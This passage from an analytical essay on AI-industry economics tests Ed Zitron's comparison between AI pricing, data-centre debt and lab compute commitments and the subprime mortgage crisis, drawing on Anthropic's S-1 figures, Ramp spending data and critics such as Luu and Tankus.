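In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans places the price of a token between what it costs the seller to produce and what it earns the buyer. Zitron's forecast requires that tokens earn buyers little. If so, customers should leave once they see the real bill, which many companies first saw in 2026.

Rosenthal argues on DSHR's Blog that the labs had created demand by subsidising it, and that their business customers had second thoughts when the labs cut the subsidy. One chief executive told the Financial Times that spending went up sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved the company to token pricing in May. Uber's technology chief had already used up the AI budget he thought he would need. Readers of the post added reports that Tesla had capped employees at $200 of AI use a week and Red Hat at $300 a month. *AI bill shock*, from the consultancy Analysys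 Mason, describes the same reaction at large enterprises and adds that they find the new bills hard to forecast.

Much of this was a cutback in use that the companies had encouraged. Some Tesla teams had ranked employees by token use, and engineers were using thousands of dollars' worth a week. Amazon and Meta had similar leaderboards, which Roytburg says they dropped in May, but an employer can stop rewarding token use without deciding that AI is worthless.

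Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, although growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue is an imperfect test of whether customers suffered, because a customer whose bill rises sevenfold adds to sales until it cancels. Two quarters of growth after the April and May changes make a mass departure of customers unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower one.

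In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of the two labs' business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price per token fell 22% at Anthropic and 38% at OpenAI. If the big spenders saw similar price falls, they were using perhaps 15% to 45% more tokens per employee while spending less. They were bargaining and switching to cheaper options, which hurts the labs, but Zitron expected losses to force prices up until customers left. Rosenthal's version fits this better, since he sees the labs' price war as a sign that they cannot charge enough.

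The evidence that customers get little for their money is stronger than the evidence that they are leaving. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had not grown. Companies can keep paying for a while out of hope or because their rivals are paying, and the other 63% appear to be doing something like that. Companies judged the effect themselves, but 37% is still far above the zero Zitron found in 2024.

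### Cheaper models as a ceiling on prices

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far the labs can raise prices. DSHR's Blog cites a comparison in which a million tokens each of input and output cost $5.22 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, $30 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model came close to the other two on several benchmarks. Rosenthal suspects that DeepSeek subsidises its prices too. A subsidy matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because any cloud company can serve the model and has to cover only the cost of running it.

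How many customers have switched to Chinese or open-source models is unclear. According to figures Rosenthal quotes for the world's 20 most-used models, Chinese models' token use rose from 80% of American models' in May 2026 to 185% in June. Among businesses on Ramp, only 3.6% used open-source or Chinese models. These figures can both be right, because the first covers tokens worldwide and the second covers American companies, which provide much of the American labs' revenue.

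Those companies mostly switched to cheaper models from the same labs. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, which its finance chief said made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. The threat of losing customers can keep prices down even if few customers leave. However, some Chinese companies have raised their prices as computing costs rose. Tencent's cloud prices rose more than fivefold in March 2026, and Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance raised theirs too.

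### The plateau that did not come

Zitron expected customers to refuse higher prices largely because he believed models had stopped improving. He argued that they would keep making things up just as often, so they would not become more useful. Luu points out that people could already see ways around this in 2024. For example, a program can run the code a model writes, send back the errors and have the model try again until the tests pass, so an unreliable model can still produce working software.

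In December 2024 Zitron wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he still described models as "basically the same as they were a year ago". Later systems have refuted this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how many they complete to a professional standard. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, scored 17.9%. Between the two releases, the price fell by 20%.

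Because models improved, OpenAI could charge five times as much for its best model as it had for GPT-5 and still find buyers. But cheaper models improved too. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that businesses will pay high prices, but they compare expensive products with mid-priced ones that "are also really good". Better models raise what customers would pay for AI in general, but they also make it harder to charge a premium for the best ones.

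### Luu's review of the predictions

Luu's 2026 review covers much more than the subprime essay. A Reddit post mocking Zitron's record prompted it. Luu worried that the poster had picked the worst examples, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the linked posts. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread or that could not be proven false, and scored only those with known outcomes.

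Luu found Zitron wrong on nearly everything, usually with bad reasoning too. For example, Zitron had said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Luu's method is better than picking out the worst mistakes, but one person chose and scored the predictions, and he is open about his low opinion of Zitron's work. He also expects his post to contain several errors. The review is a good reason to distrust Zitron's confidence, but a weaker guide to any single claim, such as the one about flat fees, where the 2024 essay did fairly well.

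Luu defends Zitron on one prediction, which the Reddit post had marked as failed because OpenAI did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu accepts that events did not falsify the prediction, but he did not score it because a company that spends more than it earns can hardly do anything else. That is reasonable for a scorecard, but OpenAI's dependence on new money is central to the subprime argument, and a successful funding round does not remove it.

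## How well does the comparison with subprime mortgages hold?

A company can lose customers by raising its prices without endangering any banks. Rising mortgage payments in America endangered banks because the homeowners, their lenders and the investors behind the lenders were all deep in debt.

About 80% of subprime borrowers had adjustable-rate mortgages, with a low introductory rate that reset after two or three years. In *Concentration Risk*, Zitron quotes a Federal Reserve governor who said that a typical reset in early 2007 raised the rate from 7% to 9.5%, adding $350 to the monthly payment. Many lenders had checked only that borrowers could afford the introductory payments, so borrowers counted on refinancing (replacing the old loan with a new one) before the reset. That worked while house prices were rising. Once prices fell, many borrowers could neither refinance nor sell for enough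 to clear the debt. They defaulted, and the sale of their homes pushed prices down further. Banks had packaged the mortgages into bonds, and slices of those bonds into further securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which spread the losses to investors around the world. Some of these investors were banks that had borrowed so much that a small loss could ruin them.

### Subscriptions as introductory rates

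Zitron worked out the parallel with mortgages in the spring of 2026, in *The Subprime AI Crisis Is Here*, on Where's Your Ed At. His example is a $200,000 mortgage whose rate resets from 4.5% to 6.5%, so that the monthly payment rises from $1,013 to $1,254, or almost 24%. He matched four parts of the AI business to the mortgage market:

- Flat-fee subscriptions are the introductory rate. They hide the real cost while customers build their habits around the product.
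- Models that use more tokens are the variable rate, because the bill can grow while the list price stays the same.
- Switching to whichever provider has the best deal is refinancing.
- AI startups are the houses. They hold their value only while investors believe that somebody will buy the company or its shares.

The first two describe well what happened to companies that moved from flat fees to metered billing. But the increases Zitron had in mind were far larger than a mortgage reset. He asked whether people paying $20, $100 or $200 a month would accept $130, $1,300 or $2,500, which is 6.5 to 13 times as much. A rise of 24% was enough to ruin homeowners because they owed the money and could lose their homes. A Claude subscriber can cancel and owe nothing, and someone who paid for a year in advance can lose only what they paid. If many subscribers cancel, the lab loses sales and may fail,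 but this leaves no bad loans among its customers.

Switching AI providers is a poor match for refinancing a mortgage. Refinancing depended on house prices, so when prices fell, almost all borrowers lost the option at once. An AI customer can switch if a rival wants the business, and this gets easier as competition increases. When Claude users complained about their limits in March 2026, OpenAI reset the limits on its own coding tool, which Zitron took as an attempt to win them over.

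A failed startup may leave little worth selling, whereas, as Zitron observes, "at least you can live in a house". But startup investors mostly buy shares, so if the company fails, they lose their money and the loss largely stops with them. When house prices fell, by contrast, banks were left with loans for more than the houses were worth.

Zitron had earlier compared the startups to houses, but in September, in *Concentration Risk*, he compared them to borrowers with "NINJA" loans (no income, no job, no assets), because they pay the labs with investors' money. This usefully adds to the argument that if startups can't raise venture capital, the labs lose some of their revenue. Still, a startup that buys tokens is a customer and owes the lab little beyond its latest bill. OpenAI chose to cut off one such customer, Cursor (now part of SpaceX), which was due to bring it over $1 billion in 2026,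 about 3% of projected revenue, according to a WIRED report that Zitron cites.

### Data-centre debt

Zitron's July essay on Where's Your Ed At, *The Subprime Data Center Crisis*, is about actual loans. For each project, a developer sets up a separate company called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which borrows money, buys chips and rents out computing power. The rent pays the running costs first, then the lenders in order of seniority, then the developer. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.6 billion through two SPVs to supply OpenAI. If OpenAI stops paying for three months, the SPVs stop passing money to CoreWeave.

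Zitron calls the data centres the subprime mortgages of the AI bubble and the SPVs its CDOs. The mortgage comparison is reasonable, because a borrower whose data centre has no paying tenant can default on the loan. The collateral is also worse than a house, since chips lose value with age and lenders would be selling them into a glut.

The second comparison is weaker. A CDO mixed slices of many bonds, so investors struggled to see what they owned, while an SPV usually holds one project with a known tenant. SPVs are dangerous mainly because so many depend on the same few tenants. If OpenAI stopped paying, many of these loans would go bad together. Some of the debt is also hard for outsiders to see. Meta owns 20% of the company building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana and could lose up to $46 billion on it, but the project's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

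Zitron wrote that developers were building over 15 times more data centre capacity than customers wanted. He compared $1.68 trillion a year in rent from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres with $120 billion of current demand. But Sightline Climate, the research firm behind the 190-gigawatt figure, counted only about 15 gigawatts due by 2028 as under construction. At Zitron's price per megawatt, those data centres would bring in about $130 billion a year, so demand would have to roughly double to fill them. Zitron distrusts the construction count, and his alternative, based on Nvidia's expected chip sales to the end of 2027, requires $435 billion a year, which is less than four times current demand. That would still be a large increase, but Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in two quarters of 2026.

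The analyst Ben Thompson expects AI agents to increase demand enough to fill the data centres. *The subprime layer*, a newsletter essay sympathetic to Zitron, argues that he may be right but that the demand could still come too late, because the loans require payments every quarter.

### What the labs have promised to pay

The labs' compute commitments are the closest counterpart to mortgage debt. These are contracts to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not the labs use it. In September, Zitron compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, which he put at $1.3 trillion, to adjustable-rate mortgages, with the hyperscalers as the banks. The labs pay little when they sign, and the large payments start when the capacity arrives, much of it from 2027. He calls this a "reset wall", after the mass of mortgages that reset in 2007 and 2008. The $1.3 trillion is a rough figure because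 it adds OpenAI's projected spending to contracts that Anthropic had signed.

These bills also differ from a mortgage reset in an important way. The homeowner paid more for the same house, while a lab's bill rises because it is getting more computing, which it can use to earn more. The lab is more like a landlord who has agreed to buy many more houses on fixed dates and is relying on finding tenants for them.

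Anthropic's S-1 made its compute commitments much clearer, although reports of the total vary widely. The figures below come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Tully and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

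| Billions of dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 276 | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, regardless of use |
| 441 | The non-cancellable 70% of seven contracts worth 630 |
| 475 | Minimum cloud purchases from the main partners |
| 567 | Planned spending on compute, at most |
| 750 | Cloud purchases plus chip leases, at most |
| 895 | All commitments in the filing of 2 November |
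| 901 | Purchase and lease obligations in the filing of 10 November |

Most of the spread comes from whether the count includes chip leases and whether it includes contracts Anthropic can cancel. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs to May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Counting from October 2026, Anthropic would pay $40 billion if the deal runs to the end, and less than $4 billion if it gives notice immediately.

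Tully's $441 billion is a reasonable low estimate of what Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The high estimate is about $680 billion, which is the $895 billion total minus the $213.8 billion subject to conditions or termination rights. Payments run as late as 2045, and at least those to the three big cloud companies are due only as the companies deliver the capacity.

In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, or roughly $1 for every $40 it is obligated to pay. Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Subscribers' freedom to cancel therefore weakens the mortgage comparison for customers but strengthens it for Anthropic.

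Anthropic's payments over the next year look manageable. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Zitron relied on much higher analysts' estimates, in which Anthropic would spend over $126 billion at Amazon and Google alone in 2027.

Anthropic's obligations through 2030 total $451.6 billion. If that total includes the first year, the rest averages $117 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to support that average, three times its current rate.

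A lab can also get into serious trouble without losing customers if its revenue stops growing. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and the share sale described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would bring in another $56 to $63 billion before fees. If revenue stayed flat and its other costs were unchanged, the company would run out of money in about three years. This is a rough estimate, and Anthropic would cancel what it could and probably try to renegotiate the rest.

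Some of Anthropic's financing looks more like a risky mortgage than anything in Zitron's original comparison. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover the rent on Anthropic's chips. The 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, as it did on mortgages whose balances grew every month. At that rate, a $42 billion balance would reach $54 billion after three years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money when it needs it most, just as homeowners could lose the chance to refinance.

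### Would the damage spread?

*Credit Crunch* (Zitron, October 2026) adds the cost of borrowing to the argument. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt, which influences most other lending rates, had passed 5.3%. Zitron expects the AI labs to need at least $50 billion of debt a year, probably with junk credit ratings. In the subprime comparison, these borrowing costs correspond to the Federal Reserve's 17 rate rises before the mortgage crisis.

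Lending to AI projects did tighten. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Small data-centre developers, unlike Anthropic, often cannot wait for better terms. Parekh expects construction to continue at a slower pace, which would hurt developers but also reduce the oversupply that Zitron fears.

The main published objection to the comparison concerns how losses would spread. In July, Nathan Tankus, who writes the newsletter Notes on the Crises, answered Zitron's data-centre essay with *No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI's "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"* (2026). Tankus wrote that his argument would hold even if developers abandoned data centres on the scale Zitron expects, and he set aside how much computing customers will buy. He had sent Zitron a draft, and they agreed that Zitron would write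 a response focused on investment by companies outside the four largest. Zitron does not appear to have published it.

Zitron's own figures give Tankus a good deal of support. In the spring he wrote that AI's economic footprint was "quite small" beside the trillions of dollars of mortgages and CDOs involved in 2008. In *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, Zitron also rejects the idea that the industry is too big to fail. In July he estimated data-centre debt at $500 to $750 billion, and he thought lenders could lose 80% of it, or $400 to $600 billion. That would be a terrible loss, but CDOs multiplied the mortgage losses in a way that would not happen with this debt. By one count he cites, CDOs contained or referred to 5,500 mortgage bonds more than 36,000 times, so a single bad bond could cause losses in six or seven places.

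Zitron accepts this difference but argues that AI doesn't need such a web of contracts, because each loan is so large that ten or fifteen failures could start a panic. He points out that Lehman Brothers lost only $2.8 billion and $3.9 billion in its last two quarters. But Lehman was leveraged about 25 times in 2005, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets could have wiped out its capital. AI losses could spread in the same way only if they fell on someone equally fragile.

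A risk like subprime is most likely to be found in private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks. An analyst Zitron quotes says these funds hold at least $200 billion of AI data-centre debt, about 8% of their lending. If they lost 80% of that, they would lose 6.4% of all their loans. Most could survive this because they borrow much less than Lehman did. But the losses would be uneven, and some of the money belongs to pension funds and insurers. Moody's estimates that banks have about $1.4 trillion of exposure to private credit. Banks have to hold capital against such losses, though Zitron says they don't have to keep reserves.

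Private credit already has problems outside data-centre lending. Morningstar's *It's the worst time in years to invest in AI credit markets* reports that over a quarter of software loans are in distress and that borrowers are paying interest on a tenth of all loans by taking on more debt. To the extent that lenders worry about AI replacing software companies, software loans should do better if AI disappoints, which would offset some of the data-centre losses.

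Some of the harm could come through higher interest rates, even if no borrower defaults. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* links the scale of AI borrowing to government bond yields near their highest since before 2008. Higher yields make borrowing more expensive even for people with no connection to AI.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, wrote in its 2026 annual report that the AI investment boom "raises questions about the sustainability" of current conditions, as quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *sometimes it's less about the facts and more about who's saying them* (2026). That passage is about whether the boom can last, not whether its end would damage banks. The economist Mark Zandi went further in December 2025, calling borrowing by AI companies a "mounting potential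 threat to the financial system" (Fortune, 2025). He was writing about bonds from the ten largest AI companies, including Meta, Amazon and Alphabet. The biggest of these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits, whereas few subprime borrowers could have paid for their houses out of income.
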